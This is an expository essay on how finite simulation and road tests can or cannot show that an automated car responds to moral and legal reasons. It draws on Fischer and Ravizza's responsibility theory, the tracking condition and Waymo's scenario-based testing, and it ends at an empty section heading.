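# Inferring reasons-responsiveness of autonomous systems from finite testing

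## The claim to be tested and the vocabulary of driving tests

Reasons-responsiveness is the property of recognising and acting on reasons across a range of possible situations, not only the one that actually occurs. The idea comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used it in 1998 to describe the kind of control people must have over an action to be fairly held responsible for it. Philosophers of technology have since applied it to machines that act without a person directing each movement, such as autonomous weapons and automated cars. Engineers test automated cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, but any such programme consists of finitely many tests. A claim that a car is responsive to reasons also covers what it would do in situations that no test has included.

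### A car behind a cyclist

An automated car catches up with a cyclist riding at half the car's speed on a two-way road. The law forbids drivers to cross the double solid line down the middle, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put this case to 18 specialists in automated driving in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on it in *CARE-Drive*. They took the case from footage of a Tesla whose Full Self-Driving Beta software kept the car behind a cyclist for an extended period although the other lane was visibly free.

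Oncoming traffic and the law are reasons for the car to stay behind the cyclist, and the delay is a reason to overtake. In a simulated version of the case in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a car that followed the cyclist took 35 seconds to reach its goal, while one that overtook took 18 seconds but broke the lane rule. The cyclist's discomfort is also a reason to overtake. In the studies cited in *CARE-Drive*, cyclists felt more at risk when a car had followed them for about twenty seconds.

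The specialists disagreed on how to weigh all this. Only one, whose field was the law of automated vehicles, said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Several said that it should overtake despite the line. Specialists also cited some of the same reasons for both options. One cited safety for following, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it for overtaking, because a slow car disrupts traffic and creates risks of its own.

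Suppose now that the car stays behind. It might do so because a lorry is approaching, or because of the double line. The software might also follow any slow object ahead at a fixed distance, whatever else is happening. To choose between these explanations, we have to say what the car would have done if the lane had been empty, or if the line had been a broken one.

### Fischer and Ravizza's standard

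Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires *guidance control*. An agent has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that produced the action is moderately reasons-responsive and is the agent's own, which means roughly that the agent has taken responsibility for acting on it. A mechanism is whatever process produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a phobia, or deliberation under a strong drug.

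Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, quote the full definition of moderate reasons-responsiveness. It concerns what the agent would do if the reasons were different but the agent acted on the same mechanism that actually produced the action. The agent must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outsider who knew the agent's values and beliefs could understand. Fischer and Ravizza call this *regular receptivity*. The agent must also act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible scenario, which is *weak reactivity*.

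Coates and Swenson explain receptivity with an example that follows one of Fischer and Ravizza's. Tickets to the Super Bowl cost $1,000, and Eric recognises the price as a reason not to buy one. If he would not see a price of $1,001, $1,002 or $2,000 as a reason not to buy, it is hard to believe that he understood why $1,000 was one. The definition therefore requires a pattern of recognition, because a single instance is not enough.

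The same thing can happen with the car. Its software might hold it behind the cyclist when an oncoming van is five seconds away, but send it into the other lane when the van is four or three seconds away. The run at five seconds looks like a response to oncoming traffic, but the other two show that it wasn't, since a nearer van is a stronger reason to stay behind the cyclist.

Reactivity is a separate capacity because people can recognize a reason and still fail to act on it. An agoraphobic may accept that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, yet find it extremely difficult to leave the house. Coates and Swenson's own example is Marcia, who is depressed and breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Her mechanism is her practical reasoning as the depression affects it, and the test must hold that mechanism fixed, so what she would have done on a good day is irrelevant.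 She admits that she had reason to go and that she has been failing all her friends lately, so her recognition of reasons has a pattern. She would also have left the flat if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars or if the building had caught fire, which is enough for weak reactivity. Marcia therefore meets the standard, although Coates and Swenson hold that she deserves less blame than a friend who stayed at home to watch a film.

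For Fischer and Ravizza, a judgement about what Marcia did can depend on fires that never broke out, because the imagined cases serve only to show a disposition that the actual mechanism already has, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Marcia need not have been able to bring those cases about. For a car, holding the mechanism fixed presumably means keeping the same software and sensors, so test results for one version do not automatically apply to the next. The definition refers to a mechanism "of type K" but leaves open how finely to divide the types.

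Weak reactivity is a very low bar. A car that gave up overtaking when a lorry was one second away, but ignored everything else on the road, would meet it. Coates and Swenson report that Michael McKenna proposed a somewhat higher bar in 2005, requiring the agent to react in more than one scenario, though not across as wide a range as regular receptivity requires. They take no side on where the minimum lies. They suggest that control comes in degrees, and that an agent is less responsible the more a situation must differ from the actual one before the agent would respond to a sufficient reason.

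With machines, the two capacities are also hard to tell apart from outside. Marcia can tell her friend that she knew she ought to come, but if the car pulls out in front of a van, the manoeuvre alone does not show whether the software missed the van or registered it and went ahead anyway. In a modular system, where separate components handle perception and planning, engineers can look at the intermediate results. *CARE-Drive*, by Suryana and colleagues, points out that end-to-end models offer no such access, and that the verbal explanations some of them generate may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

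### The tracking condition

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate about autonomous weapons. It stood for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the term meant, and built one from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza had located the decision-making mechanism in a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main step was to widen it to include autonomous systems through which people act, so that one can ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and interfaces is responsive to reasons.

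The resulting *tracking condition* requires a human-machine system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the condition to driving and count roads, traffic signs and social norms as part of the system, because these reflect the intentions of the people who made them. On that view, the double line represents a road authority's reasons. The passenger's meeting and the cyclist's unease are other people's reasons, and the car may have to respond to all of them.

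Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking" and the logical form of the condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if the person would not believe it were it false, and would believe it were it true. Their illustration is a television viewer who sees Federer win the Wimbledon final and does not notice that the broadcaster, during a rain break, has switched to a recording of last year's match. Federer does go on to win the real one. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, yet he would have held it even if Federer had lost, so he does not know. Put a system's action in the place of the belief, and a reason in the place of the fact, and the condition becomes a pair of conditionals:

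1. If the reason were present, the system would act in the way the reason requires.
2. If the reason were absent, the system would act otherwise.

With *R* for the presence of the reason and *A* for the action, this is

$$R \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg R \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg A$$

where the boxed arrow reads "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The ordinary "if–then" of logic would be too weak. It counts as true whenever its first part is false, so a car that never met an oncoming vehicle would satisfy "if a vehicle is coming, the car stays behind" for free. The subjunctive version concerns what would happen if a vehicle did come.

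Let *R* be an oncoming vehicle too close for safe overtaking, and *A* staying behind the cyclist. A car that always stays behind satisfies the first conditional but fails the second, at least on a road where nothing else forbids overtaking. A car that always overtakes fails the first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that tracked the wrong thing when it learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier learned to detect snow. It sorted the photographs correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

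The conditionals need more care on the road with the double line, because the line remains when the oncoming vehicle is removed. Software that never crosses a solid line will stay behind in both cases, so it fails the second conditional for traffic even if it satisfies both for the law. The pair can therefore test responsiveness to a reason only in situations where the other reasons don't settle what to do. Which situations those are is a moral and legal question. Someone who thinks the line settles everything will never count an empty lane as a reason to move, and the one legal specialist among the eighteen seems to have held a similar view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whether a system tracks reasons because they disagree about the norms it ought to follow. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, say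 that the framework leaves open which reasons of which agents a system ought to track. They take up Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proposal to sort reasons by how closely they bear on a particular action, from the intention to brake now to the plan of getting home safely.

The tracking condition is also stricter than the standard it came from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe Fischer and Ravizza's agent as able to act on strong reasons "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", whereas the definition that Coates and Swenson quote requires a reaction in only one possible scenario. For a car, the broader requirement is surely the one people care about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that probabilistic systems, including those that use machine learning, can satisfy the condition, and that in practice someone may have to set a threshold for how reliable the response must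 be. They also require the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which bears directly on testing, because a car that tracked the right reasons would not qualify unless someone could show that it did.

Whether it is fair to hold anyone responsible for what the car does depends on the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails this condition to a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug. Human minds may have caused the behaviour, but they lack the rational control over it that grounds responsibility. Tracking is necessary but not sufficient. A further condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one human in the chain of design and use understand the system and appreciate their own responsibility for its effects. If either condition fails, there may be nobody who can justly be blamed for a crash. On this account, users also have a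 duty to check whether the system is responsive to the reasons that apply to them, which they can hardly do without evidence from tests.

### The terms of driving tests

Engineers first limit the claim to an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions under which designers intend a driving system to function, such as certain kinds of road, in certain weather, below a certain speed. They promise nothing about how the system performs outside the ODD. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose adding a "moral ODD", which also specifies where the system ought and ought not to operate.

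Within the ODD, the unit of testing is the *scenario*. A scene is a snapshot of the road and the objects and people on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. According to *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), a scenario also includes the actors' goals and values, so its description can state that the passenger is in a hurry as well as how wide the lane is.

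*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguished three levels of detail, because safety experts need a description in words that they can discuss, while test software needs exact numbers for the same scenario. The table shows the cyclist case at each level, with values from *CARE-Drive*.

| Level | What it contains | The cyclist case |
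|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a double solid line while a vehicle approaches in the other lane |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Time to collision with the approaching vehicle: 1.7 to 8.5 s. Time spent behind the cyclist: 12 to 24 s. Another vehicle behind the car: yes or no |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 5.1 s; 18 s; yes |

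Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles would meet if both continued as they were. Here it is measured from when the car is in the opposite lane. Some authors add an "abstract" level between the functional and logical levels, which puts the verbal description into a machine-readable form.

A concrete scenario specifies what other road users do but not what the car under test will do, so its outcome is undefined, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes. Testers therefore need a *pass criterion*, a rule for judging whether a run succeeded or failed. Menzel and colleagues cite ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, which requires every test case to state the expected behaviour and its acceptable variations.

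Much depends on the pass criterion testers choose. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" for any event that interests the assessor, such as a crash, a fatality, a near-miss or a human taking over the controls. If the criterion is no collisions, a car passes whether it follows the cyclist for ten minutes or overtakes safely. That criterion may be right for measuring crash risk, but it does not test whether the car responded to the cyclist's discomfort or to the line on the road. To test for reasons, the criterion has to specify which behaviour the reasons support in that scenario, and the specialists disagreed about that in the cyclist case.

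The ODD defines which situations can occur, and the *operational distribution* gives the probability of each scenario a car will meet in actual use. On a quiet country road, a car might encounter a cyclist several times a day when the opposite lane is empty, but hardly ever when an oncoming vehicle is 1.7 seconds away. Two cars with the same ODD can have very different operational distributions if one works in a town full of cyclists. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary test driving samples scenarios from this distribution, whereas scenario-based testing deliberately selects challenging ones.

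Testers can run a concrete scenario in a simulator, on a proving ground or on public roads. A *simulator* is a program that computes the road, the traffic and often the sensor readings, and lets the driving software act in that simulated world. *CARE-Drive* replayed the cyclist case in a simulator called CARLA. A *proving ground* is a closed track where a real car meets real or dummy road users under conditions the testers control. On public roads, testers control very little.

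### Indefinitely many situations

Even the single logical scenario in the table contains more concrete scenarios than anyone can run. Time to collision is continuous, so there are infinitely many cases between 5.1 and 5.2 seconds. Testers can vary each parameter in fixed steps, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than three hundred years to run at one test per second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustive testing of an ODD is infeasible.

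The list of parameters is open-ended. A police officer might wave the car across the line, the cyclist might wobble and look unwell, or the passenger might need a hospital. These are all reasons, but none of them appears in the table. Menzel and colleagues say in a footnote that they think it is impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles, and it looks no easier to list every reason a car could encounter on the road.

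Because the claim is restricted to the ODD, nobody has to show that a car built for dry country roads responds well on ice, but the ODD still contains indefinitely many situations. The tracking condition concerns what the system would do in any of them where a relevant reason is present or absent, and a developer can test only finitely many.

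## What passing or failing a finite set of tests can settle

A finite set of tests can prove some claims about an unlimited set of situations and refute others, depending on the logical form of the claim. One example can show that a car responds to oncoming traffic in some situation, but no finite number of examples can show that it does so in every situation. "Responsive to reasons" can mean either of these claims or at least three others.

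Suppose an automated car has just overtaken a cyclist on a road with a broken centre line and nothing coming. Overtaking was legal, so the only reason against it would have been an oncoming vehicle. Suppose also that everyone agrees an oncoming vehicle is too near if it is less than six seconds away. We want to know whether the car would have stayed behind the cyclist if a vehicle had been that near. Testers run scenarios that include such a vehicle, and the car passes a run if it stays behind the cyclist.

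Some of these passes are not evidence of reasons-responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, split Fischer and Ravizza's definition of weak reactivity into four clauses. It requires a possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises the reason, and does otherwise *for that reason*. A video of the run shows only that the car did otherwise, and a car whose planning software had frozen at low speed would also stay behind the cyclist. Below, a *genuine pass* is a run that meets all four clauses. A *genuine failure* is a run in which the reason was present and the same software was driving, but the car did not act on the reason.

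### Five claims and what would prove them

Weak reactivity is the least demanding claim. If $S$ is the set of possible scenarios with sufficient reason to do otherwise, and $G(s)$ means that the car genuinely passes the test in scenario $s$, the claim is $\exists s \in S:\, G(s)$. One genuine pass proves it, so further passes add nothing. Even a thousand failures don't refute it, because the car might still pass in a scenario nobody has tried. Refuting it would require another method, such as reading the code and finding that no path through it ends with the car staying behind.

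Fischer and Ravizza's *strong responsiveness* requires that if the same mechanism operated and there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and act on it. On the standard analysis, which Coates and Swenson take from the philosopher David Lewis, such a conditional is true if its second part holds in the nearest possible world where its first part holds, meaning the one most similar to ours. The two conditionals of the tracking condition have the same form.

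A tester who knew the closest scenario could therefore settle the claim with one run, provided the car behaves the same way each time, and passes in other scenarios would be irrelevant. But it is hard to know which scenario is closest. Coates and Swenson note that adding one blade of grass to a lawn makes a trivial difference between worlds in ordinary contexts, but might not if blades of grass mattered a great deal. They conclude that similarity calls for an overall judgement and not a count of shared facts. In the car's case, the closest scenario might be one where a van appears from a side road, or one where a van that passed a minute earlier was running late. There may also be no closest scenario, since a van 5.99 seconds away is a smaller departure from an empty road than a van 5.9 seconds away, and a van 5.999 seconds away is a smaller one still. In practice, testers have to choose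 some near variants and treat them as the closest.

Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012, the online edition of a chapter from their 1998 book), reject strong responsiveness as too demanding a condition for responsibility. *State of the Art*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, explains why. Anyone who knowingly does wrong has failed to act on a sufficient reason, so the condition would excuse wrongdoers merely because they did wrong. That is a good argument about blame, but it is no reason to apply a weaker condition when deciding whether to allow an autonomous car on the road.

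A safety engineer would rather make a claim about every scenario in a stated range, for example that the car stays behind the cyclist whenever the oncoming vehicle is between 1.7 and 6 seconds away. In symbols, the claim is $\forall s \in S_R:\, G(s)$, where $S_R$ is the range. One genuine failure refutes it, although a failure in a simulator needs checking to confirm it is genuine. Passes prove it only if the range contains finitely many scenarios, testers run them all, and the car always behaves the same way in the same scenario. Suppose testers also vary how long the car has followed the cyclist and whether another vehicle is behind it. A thousand runs then allow about 22 values for each continuous parameter, with and without the vehicle behind. The tested times for the oncoming vehicle are about 0.2 seconds apart, so the tests could miss a fault that appears only within a particular tenth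 of a second.

A single test result cannot settle whether a system has regular receptivity, which requires an understandable pattern of recognizing reasons. One pass shows only one instance of recognition, and the pattern can still exist despite one failure. Fischer and Ravizza, as quoted by Todd and Tognazzini, say that everyone makes mistakes and that the degree of regularity to require is "a matter of judgment".

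A large number of passes does not settle it either. McKenna, in the notes to his 2005 paper, repeats a point from Fischer and Ravizza about Edwina, who helps a man but would have refused if he had been wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song, or had smelled of garlic, and only then. A longer list of such conditions would make her no saner. Likewise, a car that stays behind only for white vans and for lorries with their headlights on would pass a thousand tests if the testers happened to use nothing else. Even a sensible choice of tests leaves rival patterns open. A thousand passes with cars, vans and lorries fit both "the car stays behind for any oncoming vehicle" and "the car stays behind for any oncoming vehicle except a motorcycle". To choose between the two, testers need a generalisation assumption, which is a claim about the system that justifies conclusions about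 untested cases.

The motorcycle case resembles a problem that Todd and Tognazzini raise for Fischer and Ravizza. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not yours. If his recognition of reasons still counts as an understandable pattern, then under Fischer and Ravizza's theory he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not see the reason against it. If it does not count, he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

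Todd and Tognazzini consider the reply that such blindness is impossible, because anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. This has some appeal for people: if a friend admits that he was wrong to break a promise to Jim but claims he cannot see the problem with breaking one to Jill, he is probably lying or being obstinate. If it were true of cars, testers would need only one example of each type of road user. But software that learns from examples can recognise some examples of a type and miss others, as the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves shows. Todd and Tognazzini reject the reply for a different reason: Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason. They prefer to add a requirement that the mechanism be able to recognise the *actual* reason in at least one possible scenario. This has the same logical form as weak reactivity. After a collision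 with a motorcycle, one run in which the same software recognises a motorcycle as a reason to stay behind would satisfy it.

The remaining claim is that the car reacts with at least a stated probability $p$ in scenarios that contain a sufficient reason, when testers draw them at random from the operational distribution. One pass shows that the probability is not 0, and one failure shows that it is not 1. A thousand passes in a row are strong evidence against some values but not others. A car that failed in one scenario in a hundred would pass all thousand with a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, but a car that failed in one scenario in a thousand would do so about 37% of the time. Statistical methods can use such results to estimate bounds on the failure rate, but they can't prove that the rate lies within those bounds.

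| Claim | One genuine pass | One genuine failure | A thousand genuine passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts in at least one possible scenario (weak reactivity) | Proves it | Leaves it open | Prove it, but one was enough |
| Reacts in the closest scenarios with sufficient reason (strong responsiveness) | Proves it if this is the only closest scenario | Refutes it if this is one of the closest | Prove it only if they include all the closest |
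| Reacts in every scenario of a stated range | Proves it for that scenario alone | Refutes it | Do not prove it unless they exhaust the range |
| Recognises reasons in an understandable pattern (regular receptivity) | Supplies one instance | Leaves it open, since the pattern may allow mistakes | Support a pattern in the tested cases, but leave rival patterns open |
| Reacts with at least a stated probability | Rules out only a probability of 0 | Rules out only a probability of 1 | Are strong evidence against high failure rates if testers drew the scenarios at random |

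A developer could prove weak reactivity with one successful run involving a lorry, and a critic with years of recorded failures could not refute it. One good counterexample can refute the claim about every scenario, but no finite number of tests can prove it. Moderate reasons-responsiveness combines weak reactivity with regular receptivity. One run can prove the weak reactivity, but no finite set of runs can prove or refute the regular receptivity. The tracking condition covers a broad range of circumstances, so it is closer to the claims about ranges and probabilities.

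### Whether one reaction shows a general capacity

Fischer and Ravizza's argument would make a single pass much stronger evidence. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. On this view, the ability to turn recognised reasons into action is one general capacity, and an agent shows that it has this capacity by exercising it once, for any reason. Because the mechanism that reacted in the imagined case is the same kind that operated in the actual one, it could have reacted to the actual reason too. This does not imply that it would have, and Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, adds that an agent with this capacity may still find it very difficult to react in a particular context.

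The argument is important to their theory because they want responsibility to be compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, an agent who ignored a reason would ignore it again in exactly the same circumstances, so evidence that the agent was able to react has to come from cases with other reasons. Similarly, a deterministic program that failed to yield in a concrete scenario will fail every time testers replay that scenario with the same inputs. Any evidence that it can yield has to come from a different scenario, and the "all of a piece" claim connects that scenario to the one it failed.

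Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred fears fire even more than leaving the house, so he would have gone to the wedding if his house had been on fire. He therefore seems to satisfy weak reactivity, yet Mele doubts that he is responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but say he need not be blameworthy. They argue that his urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, which makes him different from someone whose brain a manipulator controls, and that his mechanism can respond even to the wedding.

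By 2006 Fischer was willing to adopt a stronger condition with "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction might not count if it took something as extreme as a fire to produce it. He admitted that the borders of these spheres would be hard to draw. McKenna, who also wants a stronger condition, says it is hard to specify how much weaker reactivity may be than receptivity.

Fischer and Ravizza imagine Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and gives it up only when a very strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. They conclude that a different mechanism is at work when the strong reason moves him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, McKenna sees no basis for that conclusion, because Brown may have one mechanism that can react only to strong reasons. In that case, his reaction to a strong reason doesn't show that he could react to weaker ones. The Encyclopedia also notes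 that Fischer and Ravizza identify mechanisms by examples and intuition, and have no principle for deciding when two cases involve the same one. Ishtiyaque Haji, another philosopher of responsibility, offers such a principle, which holds fixed the desire that led to the action, the motives behind it, and the agent's scheme of values.

Mele's and McKenna's objections are stronger for software than for people. A person plausibly has a roughly general ability to act on their own judgement, but a driving program may handle oncoming vehicles in one branch of its code and pedestrians in another. If the pedestrian branch contains a mistake, a thousand correct reactions to oncoming vehicles will not reveal it. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that each branch is a separate mechanism, as they did with Brown. That would protect the claim that reactivity is all of a piece within each mechanism, but testers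 would then need to know which branch was running to say which mechanism had passed.

The claim that reactivity is all of a piece holds in a limited form where branches of a system share components. If every detected object goes to the same planner, and the planner controls the same brakes, then one stop for a van shows that the route from planner to brakes works, and a stop for a pedestrian relies on the same route. But the planner may give a pedestrian at the kerb far less weight than a van one second away. Whether the claim holds for software therefore depends on how engineers built the particular system, which they can investigate by examining it.

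### Separating failures to recognise from failures to act

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and the car drives on. Testers can tell from the manoeuvre alone that something went wrong between the sensors and the brakes, but not whether the software failed to detect her or detected her and failed to act on it. A pass is more informative if the car yields because of her, since it must then have both detected her and acted on it.

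If a self-driving car fails to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing, testers can find out where the failure occurred if the system is modular. The perception module typically produces a list of objects many times a second, with an estimated type, position and speed for each. A prediction module estimates where the objects will go, the planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller converts these into steering and braking. If the software records each module's output with time stamps, testers can calculate the last moment at which braking would have stopped the car before the crossing, and compare the object lists up to that moment with the pedestrian's true position. A simulator supplies the true position exactly, but people have to mark it by hand in recordings from real roads.

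If nothing on the car's list of detected objects matches the pedestrian, the car failed to recognise her. If the list includes her and the software predicts that she will cross the car's path, but the planned speed does not change, the car failed to act. If the planned speed dropped and the car kept going, the fault lies in the controller or the brakes. If the software lists her as a lamp post or predicts that she will stand still, it has registered an object but not the reason to yield, which is that a person is about to be in the way. This too is a failure of receptivity. The records can also reveal a false pass, in which the car slowed for a speed limit sign and never detected the pedestrian.

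Testers can also run the components separately. They can give the planner the pedestrian's true position in place of the perception module's output and see whether it brakes. If it does, the planner can react to her when it has the right information. However, real detections may flicker on and off, and a planner that brakes for a steady true position may not brake for a flickering detection. Fischer and Ravizza's test holds fixed the mechanism that actually operated, and on the road that mechanism includes the flickering detections.

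The line between the two capacities is also less clear for software than for Marcia, who knew she ought to go to the airport and stayed at home. Many planners score each possible path and choose the best. If such a planner registers the pedestrian but gives more weight to the delay, the car still takes the highest-scoring path. One could call this a failure to react to a detected pedestrian, or a failure to recognise that she was a *sufficient* reason to stop. Testers should state which convention they use before they report how often each capacity fails.

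An end-to-end model, in which a single neural network turns camera images into a path or driving commands, produces no list of objects for testers to check. Engineers can train a second, smaller model to predict from the network's internal values whether a pedestrian is in view. If the second model succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the driving may not depend on it. Engineers can also train the network to produce a list of objects as an extra output, but it may list a pedestrian correctly while its driving commands depend on something else.

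Testers can still draw some conclusions from how the car's behaviour changes between conditions. If it yields in daylight but not at dusk, with the same pedestrian at the same distance and speed, the more likely explanation is that it failed to detect her. If it fails to yield to her in clear view only when a vehicle is close behind, the planner may be giving too much weight to the risk of a rear collision. Neither inference is certain, since the light could also affect how the network weighs a pedestrian it has detected, and the vehicle behind could affect what the network detects.

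## Scenario-based simulation: from a described situation to a verdict

To test whether a car yields at dusk as it does in daylight, testers have to produce both situations on demand. They do much of this work in simulators because, as *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) points out, exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. They start from a description of a traffic situation, turn the description into numbers, let the driving software act in the simulated situation, and finish with a verdict of pass or fail.

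### Where the scenarios come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The programme covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light in front of the taxi. Engineers first wrote a vocabulary for these conflicts, with terms for the type of road user, where it starts and ends up, the signs and signals, the road layout and the manoeuvre. Combining these terms gives a long list of candidate situations.

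The engineers then delete whatever falls outside the ODD. If the car never makes unprotected left turns, they need no scenarios for them. They also delete combinations that can't lead to a conflict, such as two cars from opposite directions that both turn right. They then add factors that could make the remaining situations harder, such as a parked vehicle that hides a pedestrian, a steep hill or a low sun.

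Next they check the list against records of human crashes. Police reports contain little about how the vehicles moved before the impact, and many crashes never reach the police, so Waymo also uses naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary drivers with video and other sensors. Later, when a test car meets a conflict that the library lacks, engineers add scenarios for it.

Waymo extended the library in this way before it moved from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and gatherings of more than 20 people within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in the suburbs. Engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

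A library built like this contains only the reasons that somebody recorded or thought of. Every scenario in Waymo's programme also gives the car the same kind of reason, which is to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. None includes reasons such as the passenger's meeting or the cyclist's unease.

Other companies also struggle to know what their libraries lack. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees said that rare or unforeseen situations are hard to anticipate and that existing databases may miss much of the variety of real traffic. Several add recorded drives or AI-generated scenarios to their collections, but one engineering manager warned that generated scenarios can become unrealistic. None described an established way to tell when a collection is complete or realistic enough,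 a problem that coverage metrics try to address. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through people they already knew and relied on the interviewees' own accounts, so the study can't show how common these problems are across the industry.

### From a range of values to a single run

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and a cyclist ahead, riding along the kerb at 5 metres per second, pulls out to pass a parked van. In the logical scenario, testers fix both speeds and vary the gap between car and cyclist from 9 to 45 metres. The car closes the gap at 9 metres per second, so the time to collision when the cyclist pulls out ranges from 1 to 5 seconds.

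In a full test, the speeds, the road surface and the light would also have ranges. Kusano and colleagues take the ranges for speeds and accelerations from crash records and recorded drives, so that the scenarios resemble what a car might encounter.

Testers must also decide what to leave out. In one of Waymo's examples, a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, where the taxi is driving. Waymo's engineers expect the same outcome whether the road has two, three, four or five lanes, so they treat the difference as unimportant. This assumption about how the software generalises is plausible, but a run on a two-lane road can't confirm it.

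Testers could draw values from the range evenly or at random, but Waymo concentrates on scenarios that are neither trivial nor impossible. Its engineers run a computer model of an attentive human driver through each group of scenarios at several response times and check statistically whether the model's failure rate changes. If it does not, the scenarios are too easy or impossible for the model, and the engineers collect more. Because the engineers choose scenarios without regard to how often each occurs, the results can't give a crash rate for ordinary driving, which Kusano and colleagues say is not their aim.

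For the cyclist, five evenly spread values will do. To make the sums possible by hand, assume that the software starts braking half a second after the cyclist moves and slows at 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to match the cyclist's speed is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 9 \times 0.5 + \frac{9^2}{2 \times 6} = 11.25 \text{ metres,}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $t$ the response time and $a$ the braking rate.

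| Gap when the cyclist pulls out | Time to collision at that moment | Smallest gap during the run | Smallest time to collision during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 5.0 s | 33.8 m | 4.5 s |
| 27 m | 3.0 s | 15.8 m | 2.5 s |
| 18 m | 2.0 s | 6.8 m | 1.5 s |
| 13.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.3 m | 0.9 s |
| 9 m | 1.0 s | 0 (contact at 5.2 m/s) | 0 |

Waymo's simulator does not need to assume a response time, because it runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as the taxi, together with a model of how the vehicle brakes and steers. Waymo records most of the sensor data for this software on a closed track, with trained drivers who keep a safe distance. Mannequins replace pedestrians where a person would be at risk. Engineers can then change the positions or speeds of the other vehicles in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. Where a track test would be too dangerous or impractical,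 as at high speeds or with a light rail train, the simulator generates all the sensor data.

The simulation does not run in real time, so the software could finish its calculations before the next simulated sensor reading arrives and react faster than it does in the taxi. Waymo therefore delays each part of the software by the 95th percentile of the time that part takes on the road. The same scenario can also turn out slightly differently each time, because messages between parts of the software may arrive in a different order. When Kusano and colleagues ran the whole evaluation about ten times with identical software, the 95th percentile of the change in a group's collision score was 1.5% of the group's scenarios.

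### What the verdict measures

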